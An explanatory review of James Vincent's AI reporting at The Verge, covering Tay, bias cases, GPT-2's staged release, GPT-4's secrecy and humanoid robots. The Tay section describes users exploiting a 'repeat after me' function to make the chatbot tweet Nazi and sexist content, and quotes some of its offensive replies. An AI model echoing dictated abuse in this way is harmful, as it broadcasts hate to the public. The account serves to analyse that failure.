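# James Vincent's AI reporting at The Verge, 2016–2024

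## James Vincent's career at The Verge and his departure

James Vincent is a journalist from London who covered artificial intelligence for The Verge, an American technology news site founded in 2011, until he left around the end of 2023. His subjects included Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, and GPT-2, a text-writing program OpenAI announced in 2019. His last article for the site was *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2024). He did most of this work before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when many of his readers had not yet used anything like it.

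Many of the systems in these stories are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write text. Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce text, images or other media in response to a prompt.

Before The Verge, Vincent was online science and technology editor at The Independent, a British newspaper. *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years* (Roush, 2023) also lists work for the London Review of Books, the Financial Times and Wired. *James Vincent*, his profile page at the agency United Agents, gives his beat at The Verge as artificial intelligence and robotics. The Economist and The New Yorker both named *Beyond Measure* (2022), his history of measurement, a book of the year.

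### The kinds of article he wrote

Much of Vincent's job was same-day news, written within hours of an announcement and largely from the company's own material. On 16 June 2023, for example, Mercedes-Benz began letting American drivers try ChatGPT as a voice assistant, and Vincent's article went up at 5:25 that morning, New York time. He reported the company's facts, including that more than 900,000 cars could join the trial, and then added his own doubts. The plan looked to him partly like a way to board the "AI hype-train", and he asked whether discussing recipes at the wheel was useful or just another distraction.

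Four days later the video company Vimeo announced three AI tools. Vincent wrote that one of them, a teleprompter, had no real AI in it, and that he had not been able to try the most important one, a script generator. Vimeo's chief product officer would not tell him which OpenAI model the generator ran on. Same-day stories usually get about this much checking. The reporter can correct a false label and question the company, but rarely finds out whether the product works. Some same-day news is also second-hand. In his 15 June story on the delayed European launch of Google's chatbot Bard, Vincent credited Politico with the original report.

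Companies and scientific journals often ease the time pressure with an embargo, an agreement under which reporters see material early and publish at a set time. The company sends out a research paper, a press release or access to a product some days ahead, which gives reporters time to read the paper properly, try the system and call researchers who had no part in it. In return, the company controls who sees the material, what they see and when the stories appear, so the first wave of coverage can be large and rather uniform. A reporter who publishes early risks being left out the next time.

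Follow-up reports come later and start from a question instead of an announcement. For his electricity article, for example, Vincent compared published estimates and asked two researchers how far to trust them. His essays, such as the June 2023 piece on what AI was doing to the web, draw on many news items to make an argument of his own. He also published interviews as standalone articles and used them in longer features. For a May 2022 feature on Ameca, a humanoid robot with an unusually expressive face, he interviewed Beth Singler, a digital anthropologist at the University of Cambridge. She told him that people start to see a possible mind in an object long before it has a face as elaborate as Ameca's. Singler (2022) reposted the passage on her site under the feature's title, *A Visit to the Human Factory*.

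Vincent's shortest pieces were posts of a paragraph or two that linked to someone else's story. In one, he noted that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet had mentioned "AI" more than 200 times on their earnings calls that week, and wondered drily whether saying it more often brought in more revenue. When the science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the Financial Times that artificial intelligence was a poor choice of words made in 1954, Vincent repeated the remark but noted that the Dartmouth workshop, the founding meeting Chiang had in mind, took place in 1956. Linking to a Forbes investigation of the start-up Stability AI, he remarked that a missed payroll might be a sign of incompetence or normal for a young, fast-growing company. These posts contain little reporting, so they are better evidence of what he noticed and doubted than of what he had found out.

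### Dates, title and successors

Roush reported on the trade site Talking Biz News on 21 December 2023 that Vincent was leaving The Verge. Roush gave his time there as eight years in the headline and nine in the first sentence, which puts his arrival in about 2014 or 2015. Either way, he was there for all the AI reporting from Tay onwards. Roush gave no reason for the departure.

Vincent's author feed at The Verge shows no articles between his essay on the web, dated 26 June 2023, and his electricity article of 16 February 2024. That gap of nearly eight months includes the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. His articles therefore provide a running record of the field only up to June 2023, with one later addition.

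That addition appeared eight weeks after the departure notice. The text links to a Verge news story of 24 January 2024, so he or an editor was still working on it then. It is unclear whether he wrote it as a staff member or a freelancer.

Sources also differ on his title. Science Friday, an American radio programme, calls him a former senior editor in its biography. The Verge's author page lists him as "Former Senior Reporter", and his agency and Roush also use "senior reporter". "Senior reporter" is the safer title because it comes from his employer.

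In April 2024, The Verge announced that Kylie Robison would succeed Vincent on the AI beat. She came from Fortune, where she had written a cover story on OpenAI, and started as senior AI reporter on 6 May. She stayed about a year before moving to Wired to cover the business of AI. Roush (2025), in *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent*, reproduced the announcement of her move on 21 April 2025. Hayden Field joined The Verge from CNBC as senior AI reporter on 2 June (Roush, 2025, *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter*). She still held the post in 2026, according to the conference programme of SABEW, an association of business journalists.

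The job had changed by then. The Verge said Field would lead coverage of the biggest names in AI, listing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, as well as their tools' effects on society and the response of regulators. Vincent had also covered robots, and his short posts included subjects as far from AI as Sergey Brin's airships.

### The Harper's report on humanoid robots

Vincent went on writing for magazines. His contributor page at the London Review of Books, *James Vincent*, lists an essay on phosphorus from August 2025. The piece closest to his old beat is "Kicking Robots", the cover story of the December 2025 issue of Harper's. Harper's Magazine (2025) billed it as a report on the "inflated promises of humanoid robots" and the industry's hype machine. Several companies were promising to put humanoid robots into homes and factories within a few years, and Elon Musk was saying that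 they would soon outnumber people.

Vincent found it hard to get access to the robots. In *Human(oid) Potential*, an interview for the same magazine, he and Sherrill discuss how guarded technology executives, especially robot makers, had become towards journalists over the decade Vincent had spent reporting on them. Firms have few working robots and like to show them under conditions they control. Vincent did gain access to two American makers. In Vox's *Are humanoid robots all hype?* (2026), he describes Agility Robotics' machine as a specialized warehouse robot with backward-facing knees, and Apptronik's as a general-purpose robot with roughly human proportions.

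In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), Vincent gave two reasons not to take humanoid robot companies' videos at face value. First, a robot can perform a perfect backflip without being able to adapt to the room it is in, so the stunt may be the limit of what it can do. Nvidia's director of robotics calls this the "blind gymnast". Second, a person with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers may be steering the robot off camera, in which case the video provides evidence about the robot's joints and motors but hardly any about its software.

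He also wanted to test a machine himself, so at Apptronik he asked to kick an Apollo robot. The staff refused, but gave him a broom handle with foam taped to the end. He pushed cautiously at first, then harder when they told him to, and hit the robot square in the chest. It staggered back, swung its arms forward as if reaching out to him for help, regained its footing and trotted back to stand in front of him. He told Science Friday that he was awestruck, and that the machines had become much better in the years he had been writing about them. Vincent chose when to push and, within limits, how hard, and nobody could edit the result, so the shove was a fair test of Apollo's balance, though not of whether it could do a day's work.

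Factories around the world install about half a million industrial robots a year, mostly large jointed arms that weld and paint cars. By comparison, Vincent estimated that "maybe a dozen or so" humanoids from American companies were working in factories. He offered this only as an order of magnitude, because the companies rarely discuss the number. Agility and Apptronik were placing four or five machines at a time, and not always on the most useful tasks. He also objected to reports that don't distinguish between kinds of robot. The New York Times had reported on an Amazon plan to replace half a million warehouse workers with robots over the coming decade, and Lichtman, the programme's host, remarked that a dozen humanoids seemed very far from that. Vincent answered that the vast majority of those robots would be wheeled platforms, rather like coffee tables, that carry shelves and took decades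 to develop.

Whether the gap closes quickly depends on whether robots will improve with scale, as language models did when their developers gave them far more text and computing power. Optimists expect that with enough recordings of machines handling objects, including data from touch sensors, a robot will eventually be able to wash dishes in a kitchen it has never seen. Text already existed in enormous quantities, but somebody has to make the recordings. The company 1X proposed to sell household robots that people would at first operate remotely, and to train software on the resulting data until it could take over. Some of the engineers Vincent spoke to thought that scale would work in robotics as it had in text, while others were very sceptical, and he did not claim to settle the disagreement.

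Homes are the hardest case for humanoid robots, even if the optimists are right about data. In the passage of his article reprinted by Longreads, a site that recommends long journalism, Vincent imagines a robot pouring boiling water into a baby's cup instead of a mug, or starting the washing machine with a cat inside. Such mistakes would usually do more damage than a chatbot's. A household robot also carries cameras and microphones, and an intruder could exploit the remote access its maker needs for repairs. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Vincent he was not sure the company even believed in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future". Theermann knows the engineering, but Boston Dynamics has its own humanoid and sells mainly to industry, so he is also talking down his rivals' market. Vincent guessed that warehouses would come first, because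 the work there is mostly moving things and raises fewer safety and privacy problems.

Companies that make warehouse robots with legs say that stairs, handles and narrow aisles already suit the human body, so a human-shaped machine can work in existing buildings. Vincent thought this argument had some merit, but he also found another explanation persuasive, which was that a walking humanoid robot impresses investors in a way that a better conveyor belt does not.

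Events in 2026 have tested parts of this. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds at games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The sprint shows a remarkable gain in hardware and control, but it is also close to the sort of feat the blind gymnast comparison describes. Tesla's production plans bear more directly on the numbers. According to Shah (2026), in *They're coming for our bodies*, the company tore out car assembly lines at its plant in Fremont, California, and converted them to build its Optimus humanoid, of which Musk hopes to make a million a year. Vincent's dozen was an estimate for American firms at the end of 2025 and left out Chinese makers, so it should not be treated as current. He predicted in the same interview that humanoids would take nobody's job that year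 or the next, and a factory able to build Optimus in quantity does not yet contradict that.

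## Microsoft's Tay and reporting on bias

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later. Tay wrote like a teenage girl and was intended for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's description, which the fact-checking site Snopes reproduced, Tay was built mainly from anonymized public data, plus material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. In its time online, Tay praised Hitler and called feminism a cancer. It also answered a question about the Holocaust with "It was made up" and a clapping emoji, an exchange that New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* later examined.

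Much of this was easy to provoke. Anyone could type "repeat after me" and a sentence, and Tay would tweet the sentence back. Users abused its other games too, including one in which Tay circled a face in a picture and added a message. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an example with Hitler's face circled. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in.

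Vincent's article, *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), appeared on 24 March, the day Microsoft began deleting Tay's tweets. Vincent searched through the more than 96,000 tweets Tay had sent and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat, so a screenshot of one proved very little about the program. But Tay had written some offensive tweets without such instructions. Vincent's main example, taken from The Guardian, came from an otherwise unremarkable conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

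Vincent also had evidence against the popular idea that Tay had turned into a Nazi. Within 15 hours, it had both called feminism a "cult" and tweeted "i love feminism now". It also posted two contradictory tweets about Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known trans woman, and nobody had dictated either one. He concluded that the bot had no coherent ideology, which seems right, since it put together each reply to suit the latest message.

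### Copying and learning

The headline still described Twitter as "teaching" the bot. Teaching should mean that what some users told Tay changed what it later tweeted to others. The dictated tweets don't show this, because Tay could repeat a sentence without retaining anything from it. The unprompted ones don't quite show it either. The Gervais reply may have come from what users had told Tay that day, or from the public data Microsoft had collected before the launch. Determining which would require Tay's tweets on a single subject, in order, from before and after users began pushing it. Vincent gave no times for the feminism tweets, so his readers couldn't tell whether Tay's tweets had changed over the day or had been inconsistent from the start.

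Microsoft's staff may also have influenced some of Tay's replies. In The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), Abby Ohlheiser pointed to almost identical tweets about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, all affirming that the genders are equal. She suspected that someone at Microsoft had begun editing or steering the bot. If so, some of Tay's kinder remarks about women are poor evidence of what the program would have written on its own, and the contradiction Vincent noticed is slightly less significant.

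Other reporters divided the blame differently. Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, partly blamed the badly conceived "repeat after me" function and partly Tay's learning from conversations. In Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the reporter thought it unclear how much Tay had learned at all. Statt (2016), in a later story for The Verge, *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*, wrote that Tay first parroted abuse and then began to adopt abusive positions, but he offered no dated tweets to support this sequence.

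Microsoft changed its explanation within two days. In its first statement, which Vincent added to his article that morning, the company described Tay as a learning project and said its inappropriate responses reflected "the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another statement, it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Statt noted that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail.

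An attack can't explain everything Tay said, though it is a more comfortable explanation for a company than a bot that picks up whatever people tell it. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how its reporter teased Tay on the bot's first day for failing to choose between two pop singers and got back a tweet about rape. The reporter was not part of any campaign, though other users' messages could already have affected the bot by then. It also never became public whether Microsoft had built in the "repeat after me" function or Tay had somehow picked it up.

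Vincent was too hard on Microsoft in one place. He wrote that companies of its size "forget to take any preventative measures" against prejudice, although a few paragraphs earlier he had said it was unclear how much Microsoft had prepared. Tay had safe, canned answers for some subjects, including Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police killed in 2014. In the apology, Lee also described stress tests and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users. But XiaoIce worked in another language and with different users, so its record was little guide to English-speaking Twitter.

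Near the end of the article, Vincent asked how developers could train AI on public data "without incorporating the worst traits of humanity". This is the problem of algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness in a system's output, which is often learned from training data. Tay was an awkward example of the problem, because a bot trained on clean data would still have repeated whatever people dictated. Vincent also asked whether it matters if a bot merely mirrors unpleasant users.

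Google used the mirror argument the same year. A Google Images search for "three black teenagers" returned mugshots, while "three white kids" returned mostly happy white children, and Google replied that its results reflected content from across the web. The survey *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) accepts that the fault may lie with society, but notes that such results can still influence what people believe. It also cites a study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, who found that image results for occupations slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes rather than just reflecting them.

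### The "AI gaydar" study

In September 2017 two Stanford researchers, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, caused alarm with a program that seemed to tell gay people from straight people by their faces. They used existing software, VGG-Face, to turn each face in photographs from a dating site into a string of numbers, then trained a second program to classify the faces from those numbers. Many headlines described the result as a machine that could tell whether you were gay. Vincent's long article, *The invention of AI ‘gaydar’ could be the start of something* (2017), began by explaining why that description was wrong.

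The most quoted figure was 81% accuracy for men. The researchers had shown the program two photographs, one of a gay man and one of a straight man, and asked which man was more likely to be gay. Guessing would be right half the time. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder, because most of the crowd is straight. In another test, the researchers used 1,000 photographs, 70 of them of gay men, and asked for the 100 men most likely to be gay. The program found 47 of the 70, compared with about seven for random picking, but the other 53 men it picked were straight. When asked for only ten, it got nine right.

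Vincent did not mention how people performed on the same task. According to The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, human judges looking at the same images chose correctly 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, compared with 81% and 71% for the program. That makes the result more impressive, but no more useful for identifying a stranger. The misreading continued after his correction. A later Coda Story article about another such program described the Stanford work as detecting sexual orientation with up to 91% accuracy, which was the figure for pairs of men with five photographs each.

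The main dispute was over what the program had detected. Kosinski and Wang thought it was mostly the structure of the face, and they saw the results as strong support for a theory that hormones in the womb affect both faces and sexuality. Greggor Mattson, a sociologist, objected that people choose dating photographs to attract a particular sort of partner, so the program may have learned how gay and straight people present themselves. Kosinski answered that VGG-Face gives very little weight to passing features such as expression. But Tom White, a researcher, told Vincent that he had used VGG-Face to distinguish neutral faces from happy ones, as well as different poses and background colours. All the subjects were white, and the sample included no bisexual people.

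White's test is a serious problem for the hormone theory. If those numbers encode expression and pose, a program trained on them can use both, and a high score can't show that it used the jaw. The researchers also tried photographs from Facebook, but those came from men who had liked pages such as "I love being Gay" and who are hardly typical of all gay men. Vincent also quoted a defender of the work, Qazi Rahman, who studies the biology of sexual orientation at King's College London. Rahman said it was "not junk science" but doubted that face shape reliably predicts orientation. Vincent himself concluded only that the program could, with some reliability, tell self-identified gay white people from straight ones on one dating site.

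He then argued that a government that persecutes gay people might use such a program whether or not it worked, so its accuracy was not the main issue. This fits with his earlier criticism, because a police force that trusted the list from the test with 1,000 photographs would have gone after 53 straight men as well as 47 gay ones.

### The pixelated Obama

In June 2020 people began feeding small, blurry pictures to PULSE, a program that turns them into sharp portraits. It produced a white man from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and white faces from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Vincent covered the argument that followed in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

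PULSE invents detail rather than recovering what was lost. It searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator from Nvidia, can produce for one that looks like the input when shrunk to the same low resolution. Very many faces pass this test, so the input does little to constrain the result. *Depixellation or hallucination* (2020), a post on the blog AI Weirdness, gives the example of a plush giraffe reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, for which PULSE returned something like the actor Benedict Cumberbatch with orange skin.

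PULSE's creators thought its bias toward white faces probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs, but allowed for other causes. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, blamed the search. He kept the same StyleGAN model, started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. He also warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples, which applies to his own pictures too. His result shows that StyleGAN could make suitable non-white faces and that PULSE was missing them. The training data could still be a cause, because a generator trained mostly on white faces may produce many more of them for any search to find. Both explanations could be true, and running each search many times on a large and varied set of faces could measure how much each contributes.

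AI Weirdness adds a cause that Vincent did not mention. Researchers usually compare such programs on a standard set of celebrity faces that is 90% white, so a program can do badly on everyone else and still get a record score, a problem that better training data would not fix.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, started the larger dispute by tweeting that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that bias matters far more in a product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher, told Vincent that failing to test the program on people of colour was astounding negligence. She also thought it odd for the head of an industrial laboratory to play down research, since companies build products from it. Vincent updated the article with LeCun's reply that he had never suggested research plays no part in setting norms. By then, LeCun had accepted on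 Twitter that bias has several causes.

Vincent sided mostly with Raji. He gave a good example of why "correct" data is not enough. A set of faces that matched the British population would be mostly white, and a program trained on it would probably work better for white people. He was less careful about the makeup of research teams, writing that it was no coincidence that white men dominate the field but offering no evidence for a causal link. Raji's point about testing is easier to defend, because a few trials with photographs of black people, whoever ran them, would have exposed the problem before release.

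### Google's missing gorillas

In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and promised a fix. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that Google had blocked the labels for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys, which Google confirmed. Vincent's *Google ‘fixed’ its racist algorithm by removing gorillas from its image-labeling tech* (2018) passed this finding on with some commentary. When Wired uploaded tens of thousands of primate pictures, Google Photos recognized baboons and gibbons but not gorillas or chimpanzees. A search for "black man" brought up people in black-and-white photographs.

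A block of this kind changes only the output. The program may still confuse the same pictures, but users never see the forbidden word. One expert had proposed in MIT Technology Review that Tay use a similar filter, which would refuse certain words or give a stock reply. Blocking a word is an easy way to prevent an insult, but it also keeps people from finding their photographs of real gorillas.

Vincent could not tell whether Google was unable to solve the problem, unwilling to spend the money, or just very cautious. He reported that the labels still worked in Google Assistant and in the image-recognition service Google sold to other companies, so Google's software could evidently recognize a gorilla. Presumably the company would not risk another mistake about a person in an app full of family photographs.

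Without an independent audit, outsiders also can't determine the original cause. A common explanation is that the training pictures included very few black people, so the program would have learned too little about the range of human faces. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists two other possibilities: the people who tagged the pictures may have used racist labels, or the engineers may not have made fairness a goal.

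*Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021), which cites Vincent's article, reports an outside audit of a related Google product, search by image. Researchers submitted 48,200 portraits and studied the descriptions it returned. When a description gave a gender, it differed from the one in the researchers' dataset for 2% of white men, 7% of black men and 12% of Asian men. Google had removed a few words from one app, but this had not fixed uneven performance across its services.

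The block lasted much longer than a quick fix should. Google Photos still could not find gorillas in 2023, and Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* describes the restriction as still in place nearly a decade after the mistake. The restriction doesn't prove that Google's newer models would repeat the mistake, because the public can't see how they would label photos while the word is blocked.

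## GPT-2, GPT-4 and claims that AI is dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it because people might misuse it. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, had released their software first and apologized afterwards. Vincent covered OpenAI's decision in three articles that year. In 2023, when the company had much more to protect, he wrote about its secrecy again.

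### The launch of GPT-2

Vincent's *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* appeared on 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that can turn a made-up headline into a full news story with invented quotations. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million links that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Some of the pages included scraps of French beside their English meanings, and GPT-2 had learned to translate a little from them, although nobody had set it that task. This range impressed Vincent more than the writing did. He said the text tended to wander off topic and was usually easy to recognize as a machine's.

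Vincent began with GPT-2's best work, an essay on why recycling is bad for the world. David Luan, OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, said it would have earned a good score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Vincent immediately added a caution from Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, that the program did so well only "a small fraction of the time". When The Verge tried GPT-2 with the prompt "Jews control the media", the program continued with similar claims and cited a book supposedly by Joseph Goebbels and the Hitler Youth. Vincent did not say how many prompts The Verge had tried, so readers could not tell how typical this output was.

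Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, feared that someone would poison public debate with "coherent nonsense". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had built similar programs, said the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that no filter could stop. Vincent added that countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia, which already employed thousands of propagandists, could scale up their propaganda "overnight". It is unclear whether he meant with GPT-2 or a better successor. Ani Kembhavi of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence doubted that GPT-2 could compete with specialized systems in practice, but nobody in the article questioned OpenAI's decision to withhold it.

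### What researchers objected to

Within days, other researchers said that OpenAI had blocked replication of GPT-2, overstated the threat and fed media hype. Vincent reported their objections later that month, along with replies from Miles Brundage, an OpenAI research scientist who worked on AI's effects on society.

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that academics who couldn't download GPT-2 couldn't check OpenAI's results or build on them, because training such a model takes a lot of computing power and data. She told Vincent that this put them "at a big disadvantage", and on Twitter she called the decision "Malicious BS". Brundage said OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and might invite more people to test the model.

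Anandkumar also thought that secrecy would not stop the people OpenAI was worried about, because a government running propaganda campaigns could easily build its own version. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training the model would take about 80 graphics processors for a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A state can find that sum easily and a small organization often can't, so OpenAI was mostly keeping out people who might have built defences. But Howard also saw a benefit in delay, and ended undecided. Computer security researchers who find a flaw help others prepare before they publish the details, and a couple of months' warning about GPT-2 might help people in the same way.

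The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected the comparison with computer security because a software company can fix a flaw, but nobody can fix the public's willingness to believe a fake article. EFF also pointed out that security researchers always intend to publish eventually, whereas OpenAI had given no date or plan for publishing.

Delip Rao, who had worked on ways to detect fake news, doubted the threat itself. He told Vincent that people who make fake news mostly copy and paste bits of other stories, so they rarely need better prose. He added that spam filters also check things like the sender's IP address and recent activity. His argument about copying doesn't fully answer Howard, who was worried about volume. A filter can match copied text, but GPT-2's text is new each time, as Vincent had pointed out at the launch. Rao had a stronger argument when he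 said that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving the danger. EFF had wanted a rigorous assessment but found only a bullet-point list of general risks.

Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts and meant to warn about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2. He conceded that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". Vincent had blurred the same distinction in his line about Russia and Saudi Arabia.

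### Hype and the embargo

Anandkumar and Rao also complained about the coverage. Vincent quoted one headline that called the AI so powerful that "it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". Rao thought OpenAI had primed reporters with its own story and that the embargo had added to the distortion. Brundage answered that OpenAI had told journalists about the model's faults and hoped they would find more by using it. He said they had, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined".

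Vincent did not say whether any of this applied to him. In the launch article, he had disclosed that OpenAI gave The Verge and other publications temporary access to GPT-2. He mentioned an embargo only in the second article, when reporting Rao's complaint, and never said that The Verge had agreed to one. It almost certainly had, since The Next Web, another technology news site, reported that OpenAI emailed the details to selected journalists under embargo, and Vincent's long article, with interviews and tests, was ready on launch day. He should have told readers of the second article that he had worked under the arrangement Rao was criticizing.

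Howard called The Verge's launch coverage "thoughtful and thorough", but Vincent had quoted him in it, so he was not a neutral judge. The Next Web scolded technology journalists in general for letting themselves become a mouthpiece, but it thought most of the reporting was deep and blamed the headlines. Vincent's launch headline did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and he described the model's failings clearly. His article lacked a critic of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, partly because of how OpenAI handled the launch. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained that journalists had seen the full model but no researcher he knew of had. Few independent experts could have told Vincent from experience that OpenAI was exaggerating.

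### The staged release

OpenAI eventually published the whole model through what it came to call a staged release, publishing smaller versions first and the full one later while watching for misuse. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI adopted the staged release in May, as a change to its original position.

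OpenAI treated each smaller version as a trial, watching what people did with it while four research institutions analysed the full model under private agreements. Worrying findings from either could have delayed the next release. The plan could work only if the small models were a fair guide to the large one and nobody else published an equivalent first. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated an open version, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

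In one of the private studies, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had chosen which samples to show, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor. It is some evidence for OpenAI's claim that the text could be convincing, but it doesn't refute Rao's point that fake news had never needed good prose.

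Vincent's third article, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), covered the full release in November. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The flood of machine-written spam had not come, which supports the critics. But the public had access only to the smaller versions until then, and text that passes for human writing is hard to detect.

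OpenAI's detector could spot GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy. Vincent reported OpenAI's view that this was too low for a detector working alone, and remarked that moderators often combine software with human judgement anyway. He did not explain how far short 95% falls. If GPT-2 wrote 100 out of 10,000 articles, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine articles. About five in six of the articles it flagged would therefore be genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Vincent had explained the same kind of problem well in his article on the "AI gaydar".

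The November headline was also unfair to OpenAI. OpenAI had cited concerns about misuse and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", a weaker claim than that GPT-2 was too dangerous to share. In February Brundage had asked people to separate what OpenAI said from what others said, and Vincent had printed the request.

### The GPT-4 interview

OpenAI was far more secretive about GPT-4, announced in March 2023, than about GPT-2. It had published a paper on GPT-2's methods but held back the full model. The 98-page GPT-4 paper gave plenty of test results but left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, to explain the secrecy, and published his answers a day after the launch in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023).

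Sutskever gave competition and safety as the reasons, and said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became capable of doing great harm. Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, since its founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. "We were wrong," Sutskever said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to give AI away if it was eventually going to be extremely powerful.

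The headline used that admission, which could mislead on its own. Sutskever was talking about the danger of future systems, but OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's details secret mainly for commercial reasons. In the text, Vincent reported which reasons mattered most before he reported the admission, so anyone who read the article in order would have seen the difference.

He also pressed Sutskever on a motive OpenAI had not offered, fear of copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said that training data was a technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply. This was the most useful question in the interview, because Sutskever could not answer it with a general argument about safety.

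Ben Schmidt, vice-president of information design at Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow. Describing the data would not give anyone a working copy of GPT-4, so safety is a weaker reason for withholding that description than for withholding the model itself. Sutskever accepted that there was "merit" in letting more people study models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

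Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the concentration of power. She wanted independent third parties to examine a model's risks and help judge whether to release it. "It shouldn't be up to individual companies", she said. Her proposal is a better answer to Sutskever than a simple demand for openness, because it would allow outside scrutiny without giving OpenAI's methods to its competitors.

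### Open models since 2023

Sutskever told Vincent that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. It has not become obvious to everyone even at OpenAI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Soon afterwards Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", a phrase Fortune used in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Altman qualified this in the full remark, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. He said that it was his personal view, that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

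That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also requires the training data and code. OpenAI did not publish the training data for gpt-oss, so Schmidt could make the same complaint about it.

Open-weight models are now fairly close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka notes that companies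 may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

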